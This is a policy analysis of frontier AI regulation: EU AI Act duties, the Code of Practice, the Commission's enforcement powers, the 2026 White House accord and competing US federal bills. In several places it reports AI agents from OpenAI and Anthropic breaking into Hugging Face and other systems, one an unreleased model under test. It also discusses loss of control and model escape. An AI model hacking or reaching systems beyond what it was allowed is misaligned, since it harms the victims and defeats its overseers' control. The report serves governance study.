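The European Union's AI Act already required developers to assess and reduce the most serious risks from their most capable models when officials in Brussels questioned OpenAI about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The officials therefore did not need to find a false advertisement or a public nuisance. A separate Code of Practice describes in detail how companies can meet this duty. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must meet the duty whether or not they sign.

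### Four duties and one way to meet them

The Act is concerned with what it calls systemic risks, which come from the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and could cause widespread harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

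Under *Article 52* in the European Commission's edition of the Act, the developer must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The notice may therefore come during training. The developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite passing the threshold, but the Commission can reject this. The Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk on its own initiative.

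*Article 55*, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives these developers four duties. They must test their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks from developing, releasing or using the models, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the models and the hardware behind them from cyberattack. The article does not mention a safety framework or define how much risk is acceptable.

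The code fills in that detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter applies only to those with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs can show compliance by following the code, which should mean less paperwork and more legal certainty. However, the safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

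A company that declines the code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission decides whether they are adequate. The legal duty still applies, but the company has more freedom to choose its methods. It has to design and defend them without knowing in advance what officials will accept.

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

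### From the first notice to release

The safety chapter requires a signatory to write a safety framework, follow it, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. The table shows the deadlines for a hypothetical developer that has no framework yet. It learns on 1 June that its training run will pass the threshold, and it plans to release the model on 27 July.

| Step | Deadline | In the example |
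|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Two weeks after learning that the model will pass the threshold | 15 June |
| Confirm the framework internally | Four weeks after the notice and at least two weeks before release | 13 July |
| Give the AI Office the framework, unredacted | Five business days after confirming it | 20 July |
| Complete a full risk assessment | Before release | Before 27 July |
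| Give the AI Office the model report | By release | 27 July |
| Give it the full report, if a delay applies | Up to 15 business days later | 17 August |

The delay in the last row is available only if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The company must also send an interim report without delay, explaining why it judged the risk acceptable.

None of these steps needs official approval. In this example, the AI Office receives the plan about a week before release, but it may not see the evidence about the model until after customers can use it. A British oil company, by contrast, normally submits its safety case six months ahead and then waits for acceptance. The code's release condition is closer to SB 53's publication condition, although officials receive the full European report and the public may get only a summary.

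The model report must contain much more than SB 53's transparency report, and it is close to a safety case. The company must justify in detail why it accepts the risk and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must include every test result relevant to the risks and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities, and describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. The random samples are especially useful because they let an official check whether a summary fairly describes what the model did.

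A signatory must normally have independent outside evaluators test the model too. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards and enough time to do the work. Under the chapter, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. The signatory may skip outside testing if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluators. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

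After release, the company must update the report whenever something seriously undermines the report's reasoning. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months unless, for example, nothing about these models has changed. If the company itself alters a model in a way that requires an update, it must complete the new assessment before releasing the altered version.

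A signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death. The attack on Hugging Face readily fits the cybersecurity category, whereas SB 53 might not have required a report.

### How a signatory judges the risk

Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must set measurable capability thresholds for each risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. This prevents a company from reaching a dangerous level before defining it, which Anthropic's 2023 policy also tried to prevent. The company must also estimate when its models will pass the highest threshold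 they have reached so far, which gives officials some warning.

The chapter sets no maximum level of risk. Each company writes its own criteria and explains why they keep the risk acceptable. It must leave a safety margin to allow for tests that missed some of the model's abilities, improvements made after testing, and safeguards that users get around. The code requires only that this margin be "appropriate", whereas Anthropic's first policy fixed its size.

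If the risk is not acceptable, a signatory must not proceed. It must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. These requirements apply to "the development, the making available on the market, and/or the use" of a model, so the company may have to stop training or internal work as well as release. In this respect the code goes further than the American state laws and resembles the pause Anthropic promised in 2023. But the company still decides whether the risk is acceptable, and "and/or" leaves some doubt about which activities must stop.

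That doubt matters for OpenAI because the public summary of its plan under the code includes no commitment to halt development and covers internal use only in some cases. Unlike outside readers, the AI Office has the unredacted framework and can ask OpenAI how it fits with the code's rule on development.

A signatory has some incentive to keep its security strong even if rivals do not, but the chapter makes one large exception to the security commitment, for any model less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes sense with regard to theft, because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. But it also lets a careless company lower the security requirement for its rivals by publishing a very capable model.

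Suppose the developer in the invented case, whose safeguard Y is six weeks late, has signed the code. Releasing the model on 2 March would break its framework. The developer could offer the model to a small group of vetted customers if that made the risk acceptable, and would not need official approval first.

The developer could also rewrite the rule on the evening of 1 March. The two-week deadline clearly covers a new framework but may not cover a late amendment. The developer would have to record what it changed and why, keep the framework at least "state-of-the-art", and send it to the AI Office within five business days. Its model report would also have to justify releasing without Y. An official could compare the new argument with the old rule. This makes the evasion more awkward than under SB 53, but officials might still learn of it only after the release.

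### What the Commission can do

The Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has had four main powers.

The AI Office can request documents and other information under Article 91 of the AI Act. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including the source code, but must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states.

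Under *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a company to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary and appropriate. If the company offers safeguards during talks, the Commission may make those commitments binding on that company and close the case, much as the American FTC does in its settlements.

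The Commission's fourth power is to fine a company for breaking the Act, refusing information or access, giving misleading answers, or ignoring a measure the Commission has requested. *Article 101* caps the fine at 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

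For a company with $40 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. But 3% of a year's turnover is about 11 days of revenue. A company that expected to lose more than that by delaying an important model for six weeks might still release it. Withdrawing the model from the European market could cost much more, so the power to demand a withdrawal is probably the stronger threat for the largest developers.

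### The first requests

In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission called technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and said it might use its formal powers if those discussions were not enough.

On 31 July 2026, two days before the powers took effect, Commission officials told reporters they were in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins by their models. Both companies had informed the Commission before making the incidents public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This is some evidence that the informal relationship works, at least when the companies expect the news to come out anyway.

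The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information" but was more complicated than the title suggests. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

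Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. One concerned security, independent outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other, sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined the informal talks, concerned those summaries and copyright. The figure of more than 30 is therefore a poor guide to how many developers had to answer questions about catastrophic risk.

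Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that by October the Commission was reviewing replies to its requests, including some from Chinese companies, and notes that a request does not prove a violation. The same month Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. The two companies had volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

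*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents. Article 55 covers risks from the "development" of a model, and Virkkunen argues that the rules apply throughout a model's life. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI could therefore argue that the duties did not yet apply to the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face attack, though this would be harder to argue for the other model.

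Some internal use may count as placing a model on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* includes use in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that helps run a company's customer service could qualify, but it is much less clear whether a model being tested for hacking ability would. If such testing does not count, the Act leaves a gap at the stage where the known break-ins happened.

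The Commission will have sources of information besides developers. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain if they think its developer has broken the rules. These companies have a commercial reason to notice problems, but they see only the released model and may not want to offend their supplier.

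### When the company follows its plan and the Commission disagrees

The case is harder if the developer keeps every promise in its framework, but the framework never required safeguard Y for a model that passes test X. Suppose the developer releases such a model on 2 March and delivers its report the same day. Officials read the report and conclude that the model is too dangerous to sell without Y.

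Even if the developer followed its framework, the Act would still require it to mitigate systemic risk. The AI Office could discuss its concern with the developer, ask for more information, consult the Board and evaluate the model. If the evaluation confirmed the concern, the Commission could ask the developer to add Y or to restrict the model until Y was ready. The Commission could fine the developer for refusing, even though it had never broken its own framework. The Commission would have to take the developer's commitments under the code into account when setting the fine.

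Under SB 53, California has no comparable way to challenge a framework that is clear and published but too weak. The European system is also stronger than the American offshore code, because officials can examine both the danger and how the company manages it.

Its weakness is that it takes time. If an evaluation began on 3 March and took the 20 business days that the code suggests for companies' own tests, it would end on 31 March. The Commission would then have 12 days to request a measure before Y was due to be ready anyway, even if the Board, the experts and the developer had caused no delay. Article 93 does not expressly require a completed evaluation before a restriction, so the Commission might move faster in an emergency, but it would then have to defend a drastic step with less evidence.

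Even a quick decision by the Commission would come too late if the developer had already published the model's weights. The Commission could persuade a company to delay a release, particularly if it had read the company's framework in advance, but the code does not require the company to wait for the Commission's answer.

### Too much paperwork, or too much discretion

Meta's complaint that the code exceeds the Act has some basis. Article 55 requires testing but does not mention outside evaluators or anything as specific as five random samples from each test. A company that signs the code takes on a good deal of work that the Act does not specify.

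Companies can decline to sign the code, but officials who have already endorsed one detailed method will probably compare every alternative with it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may influence expectations around the world. For a company like Meta, though, the reports cost little compared with training a frontier model. The chapter also lets smaller companies provide less detail, and any signatory may reuse earlier assessments that still apply.

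Someone worried mainly about catastrophe can make the opposite complaint, that the chapter has many pages of procedure but lets each company choose how much risk to accept. Much depends on the word "appropriate", which applies to the safeguards, the safety margin and the thresholds.

The code partly addresses this by defining "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. Readers are also meant to interpret its requirements in light of that purpose, so a company would struggle to defend a reading that made a safeguard pointless. Vague wording is less harmful when a regulator can ask a company what it takes the wording to mean, test the model and reject the company's answer. This protection depends on officials using those powers, which they have had only since August 2026.

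## The White House accord and the rival federal proposals of 2026

Congress has passed no law requiring frontier developers to assess or reduce catastrophic risk, so American federal officials lack the powers that the European Commission gained in August 2026. The White House responded to the summer's break-ins by AI agents with a one-page voluntary accord. Companies, campaigners and members of Congress have drafted laws that would go further.

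### One page and six signatures

President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign.

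Each company agreed to four layers of control and audit, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

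The accord sets no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it, as Mondaq points out. It does not specify who qualifies as an independent auditor, and companies do not have to publish the audits. It also does not call for companies to write a safety framework, set a capability threshold or delay a release. The board committee must ensure that problems are fixed, but the fixes may come after customers have the model.

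Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". American planners also call the city plan a constitution, and for decades it, like the accord, bound hardly anyone.

### The case for a voluntary accord

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, regards the accord as a useful building block. It argues that rules written in advance tend to be too prescriptive, whereas companies can adapt a voluntary standard as their models change. Outside auditors may find a faulty process before it hurts anyone. If something goes wrong, their reports could help a court distinguish recklessness from an honest accident. Cato also likes that companies may choose their auditors without a government licensing scheme.

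Cato adds that public promises give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) something to enforce under deception law. This works better for the outside auditor and the board committee, because it is clear whether a company has them, than for the "robust" controls the accord also calls for. Cato itself asks who would decide whether a company's controls are robust.

It also raises doubts about coverage and government power. A new laboratory that had not signed the accord would not have to follow it. Companies that signed cannot tell whether a good audit protects them from federal action, or what officials may do after a bad one.

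The main argument against relying on the accord is that companies can stop complying when it becomes expensive. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, Axios, 2026) summed up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". The American offshore safety code had similar support from industry and regulators, yet participation declined while it remained voluntary. Outsiders also have little reason to trust an audit if the company hires its own auditor and keeps the findings private.

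Still, outside audits would improve on the 2023 White House commitments. Among the state frontier laws, only Illinois's requires them, and not until 2028. If the signatories act quickly, they could have useful audits well before then. The accord also states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### The gate that nobody wrote down

Federal officials may already be holding back some models without a statute. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, claims in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Cato gives the example of export controls that amounted to market bans on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

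If these accounts are right, the accord is officially voluntary, but the US government privately requires something like approval before a model's release. Developers cannot prepare evidence for a test that officials have not described, and the public cannot tell whether officials blocked a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company. Even people who oppose a licensing system could therefore want Congress to set out when officials may block a release and how a company can challenge that decision.

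### Anthropic's bill and Amodei's outline

Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress that would do this narrowly. Because Anthropic develops frontier models, it would be among the few companies the bill regulates. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the bill builds on a framework Anthropic published in June. That framework covers a company with very large training runs if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

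These developers would test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists.

Only the Commerce Department could try to suspend a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. It would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

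Baker Botts observes that no incident disclosed so far has caused damage on that scale. Commerce could still use the power before such damage occurs, because the test concerns risk. But the test would be hard to meet. Even after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a government lawyer might have struggled to prove that a billion-dollar loss was near.

Involving a judge is a sensible protection against the unexplained bans that Cato and ARI describe. Anthropic has reason to want this protection, because it was apparently the target of such a ban. The same bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

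Amodei (2026) went considerably further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out principles for a law but no draft text. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start training a new frontier model, start using one internally, or release one. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.

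He also wants a qualified agency to set capability thresholds. If a model crossed a threshold without matching improvements in safety, the authorities could stop its training or deployment. This would turn the if-then commitments that companies now make to themselves into a public rule. The essay proposes no values for the thresholds, so readers cannot judge how strict the rule would be.

Another proposal addresses full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next generation, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. An unusual advantage of this rule is that the wait starts without proof that the model is dangerous and gives researchers time to find out whether it is.

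Anthropic is trying a shorter version itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make the next generation more capable, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

The bill and the essay appeared within weeks of each other and are hard to reconcile. The bill would let a judge halt a model only for a near-term catastrophe of a listed kind, while the essay's proposal would let a regulator stop a company from training a model. A legislator who took up the bill as "Anthropic's position" would be backing much weaker regulation than the company's chief executive now asks for.

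### Federal standards for the developer's plan

ARI's blueprint addresses a gap in SB 53, which lets a developer comply even if its framework is too weak. Developers would still write and publish their own frameworks, but a federal regulator would set minimum standards for them. The regulator could raise the standards at each review but could not reduce the public's safety margin. The rules would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would apply to internal use of models as well as release.

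Government examiners would check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. ARI models them on the Federal Reserve staff who continuously supervise the largest American banks. Accredited private firms might later help check compliance, but the government would always judge the framework itself. This is close to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, but with minimum standards that keep rising.

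ARI also proposes ways to stop developers from shopping for lenient auditors. Developers would pay the private auditors through a fund run by the regulator. No auditor could get more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and in the final phase the government would assign one of the two auditors that examine each area of risk.

In an emergency, a senior official could immediately halt development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI expects officials to need this power rarely, because each framework would already state when the developer must stop. If the government and the developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would halt until they resolved the disagreement.

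The blueprint depends on the government hiring enough examiners who understand frontier models. ARI concedes that the government probably could not keep up with every developer and every risk as the industry grows. The regulator that approved BP's spill plan had the legal power to refuse it but lacked the staff to use that power well.

### OpenAI's proposal and the bills in Congress

OpenAI, another company that would have to obey the resulting law, proposed in June that Congress write SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law. The duty to publish and follow a safety framework would then apply nationwide, as would Illinois's outside audits if Congress kept them. OpenAI already has to prepare for the three state laws, so a federal version would probably add little to its burden.

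Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The bill would require frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, internal use or deployment after finding "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

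Licensed private verifiers would do the auditing, and PolicyRisk reports that they would have broad immunity from lawsuits over the harms they assess. People could sue a verifier over death or serious injury only if its wilful misconduct caused the harm, so a careless verifier would face little risk of being sued by victims. ARI would allow some immunity while the government still does the main examination, but wants that immunity to shrink as more comes to depend on the verifiers.

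On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, with required frameworks, civil penalties and emergency powers over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy argues that companies should "show they've done their homework before those systems go into wide use". The announcement does not promise to require approval before release, although Maloy's wording suggests a precondition. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different SAFE AI Act, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would lead a process to test and verify models.

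The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Even the higher fine is less than a fifth of the daily revenue of a company that takes in $40 billion a year.

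Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced that bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it probably would not have covered the breach. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and the attack began in a test. It also applies to systems that a company offers to others, whereas the attack involved an unreleased model.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the strictest bill. It would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress creates a federal agency to protect the public. Casar thinks slowing down is not enough and repeated his call for a ban after reading Amodei's essay, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

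| Proposal | Who writes the plan | Who checks it | Who can stop a release | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No written plan required | Auditor chosen by the company | The company | Nothing to prove to an official |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Developer | Evaluators registered with Commerce | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Commerce must show a near-term risk of a listed kind |
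| Amodei's outline | Developer assesses its own risks | Government or licensed outsiders | Regulator | Regulator must find unacceptable risk; above a threshold, the developer must meet a safety standard |
| ARI's blueprint | Developer, to federal minimums | Government examiners, later with private firms | Government for 72 hours, then a court | Government must show severe harm in an emergency; otherwise a disputed safeguard means a halt |
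| OpenAI's proposal, if it copies the state laws | Developer | Outside auditors, as in Illinois | No official in advance | Government must prove a breach afterwards |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Developer | Licensed private verifiers | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary must find an imminent catastrophic risk |
| SAFE AI Act outline (Jacobs) | Developer | Outside reviewers | Federal emergency authority | Government must find a serious and immediate danger |
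| AI Kill Switch Act | No safety framework required; developer must be able to shut down | Homeland Security | Homeland Security, after an incident | A covered incident must have happened |

### When the evidence is unclear

The last column matters most when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, which is usually true. In the hypothetical case, safeguard Y is six weeks late and the model has broken into a simulated company network. Officials think it could do the same to a real one, while the developer replies that real networks have people defending them, and both could be arguing in good faith.

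Under Anthropic's draft bill, this uncertainty favours release, because Commerce has to persuade a judge that a disaster is foreseeable and near. The FRONTIER Act would allow faster action, since the Secretary could act on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, but a cautious Secretary might hesitate to call the danger imminent based on a simulation.

Under ARI's blueprint, the developer's own framework would require Y, or an alternative that satisfied the examiners. If the examiners disputed the alternative, the developer would have to delay the model. That would give the developer good reason to present evidence early, as British oil companies do with their safety cases. But a slow or unreasonable examiner could delay a model just by remaining unconvinced, so such a law would need a deadline for settling disputes.

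Most of the federal bills would thus make a safety plan binding without making it a condition of approval. Their powers to stop a model apply only in an emergency, which is especially hard to prove before the model is released. Tam, in *United States*, lists evaluations before deployment among the ideas in the bipartisan proposals, but requiring a test does not hold a model back unless someone has the authority to reject the result.

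### How a federal law could weaken the rules

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar the states from regulating a subject at all. Lawyers call this preemption. A new federal duty could therefore leave developers with fewer binding obligations than they have now.

A federal law that made the accord's four layers compulsory and barred states from regulating frontier safety could make developers less accountable, even if it were called the country's first national AI safety law. It would require every covered developer to have an outside auditor, which California does not. But it would end California's requirements that developers publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state, and the accord contains none of those duties.

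Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of what the state frontier laws cover. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the bill would keep generally applicable laws. California's Attorney General could therefore probably still sue a developer for deception or public nuisance, but states could have much less room to write their own AI safety duties.

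Trahan published a revised summary on 19 November under which federal law would displace only less protective state laws. Supporters call this a federal floor. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The text had not appeared by the end of November.

Under a federal floor, someone must still decide which law is more protective. A state might require stricter audits than Congress but allow more time to report an incident. ARI would compare the laws duty by duty, so that following federal law satisfies a state requirement only where the federal duty covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well. This takes more work than comparing whole statutes, but a state would not lose its stricter audit rule because its reporting deadline was weaker.

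The administration wants a single, light national standard. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national rule. It has also opposed state bills directly. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a letter in which officials said they were "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill in Utah that would have required public safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. The bill then died in the state senate.

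An executive order cannot repeal a state law, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has consistently argued. Congress could, but it has been reluctant. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws. In June 2026 a draft of what became the FRONTIER Act proposed a three-year freeze. In a letter, 203 lawmakers from 42 states objected that companies would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court.

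The industry argues for consistent rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warned in a debate on 1 December that differing state rules are especially costly for small businesses. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, also quotes the reply of Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Schruers's point is fair for AI rules in general but weaker for frontier safety, where the laws exempt small companies from most duties and New York and Illinois largely followed California's design.

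Amodei now sides with the states on this question. He wants federal law to set a floor, and he would not let a company escape liability for carelessness by showing that it followed the rules. TheZvi also notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opposes broad preemption. Anthropic's draft bill would still override some state laws, so legislators should ask the company which position it will lobby for.

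### Votes in the new Congress

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. Lau and colleagues put the Democratic majorities at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party.

The president's veto is a much higher obstacle. Overriding one takes 67 senators and 290 members of the House, including about 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. According to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, that would be hard to achieve without weakening a bill until it does little, but popular individual measures, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and shutdown powers, have better prospects. Congress could attach some of these to legislation it has to pass anyway.

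One of those measures could be a precondition for training. Members of both parties dislike the idea that China may be stealing model weights, so 80,000 Hours suggests that Congress could make companies fix their security before they train more powerful models. Such a rule might win votes from people who care little about the other risks. But RAND found that full protection against the most capable states is not yet possible, so Congress would have to decide how much security is enough, or help to provide it, before it could tell developers when they may start.

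## The arguments for and against requiring an approved plan first

Under most of the federal bills, a developer could release a model unless officials showed that an emergency was near. An approval condition would reverse this, so the developer would have to wait until officials accepted its plan. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. The worst harms from a frontier model would fall mostly on outsiders, and nobody could undo them.
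2. Competition wears down the safety promises that companies make voluntarily.
3. Penalties after the event come too late.
4. A developer should therefore need permission first.

### Testing the case for permission

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a detailed proposal for approving AI models, argues that developers and their users collect most of the rewards from a frontier model, while whole populations share the risk of a catastrophe. That imbalance alone would not justify requiring prior approval, since factories also harm their neighbours and the law usually lets them operate under general rules with penalties for breaches. A stronger argument is that some harms from AI may be irreparable, because nobody can take back stolen weights or an engineered disease. Most harm from AI so far has been more ordinary, so this argument supports prior approval only for models that might do much worse.

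Researchers disagree about how likely that is. Hadfield notes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton think governments should act immediately against existential risks from AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, thinks such fears are ridiculous.

Competition has weakened some promises. Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause partly because rivals might not follow, and Salvador cites a newspaper report that OpenAI pressed its safety team to rush tests to meet a launch date. Yet both companies also stopped some of their work voluntarily in 2026. Competitive pressure supports making plans binding more than it supports requiring approval first. A law that made every company follow its framework, with penalties large enough to deter violations, would also protect careful developers from rivals who would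 otherwise cut corners.

The claim about timing favours requiring approval beforehand over penalising companies afterwards, and its most persuasive example comes from the history of drug regulation. In 1937 an American company checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance of a new liquid medicine, which contained a poison used in antifreeze, and sold it mainly for children with strep throat. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the medicine, but more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

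A toxicity test would have revealed the poison. Harm from a frontier model may be just as irreversible, but nobody has a test for it that is as cheap and reliable.

The threat of a penalty can deter a company before anything goes wrong, but the threat stops growing once the damage exceeds everything the company owns, and no company could pay for a pandemic. An emergency power to halt a model helps only if officials learn of the danger in time.

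Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion depends on two more. Officials must be able to tell a dangerous plan from a safe one reasonably often, and the harm they prevent must outweigh the benefits lost by waiting. Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that reviewing a model costs society $5 billion in delayed benefits and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The review is worth having if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point. Nobody knows the real numbers, so people who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether to require approval.

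### An aircraft certificate for an AI model

*Certified Safe* bases its proposal mainly on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify a new type of aircraft before a company can sell it. A federal agency would oversee any model that a developer planned to train with more than 10^26 operations. The developer would go through five phases, from early design to public use, and would need the agency's agreement to enter each new phase.

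Before training, the developer would apply for a Training Authorization. The developer would describe the model and its data, state how much computing power each stage of training would use, and show that its data centres were secure enough for a model as capable as the one it expected to train. It would also predict the model's test scores at checkpoints during the run, with margins of error, and prepare safeguards for a model somewhat more capable than predicted. A board of officials and independent experts would check the application.

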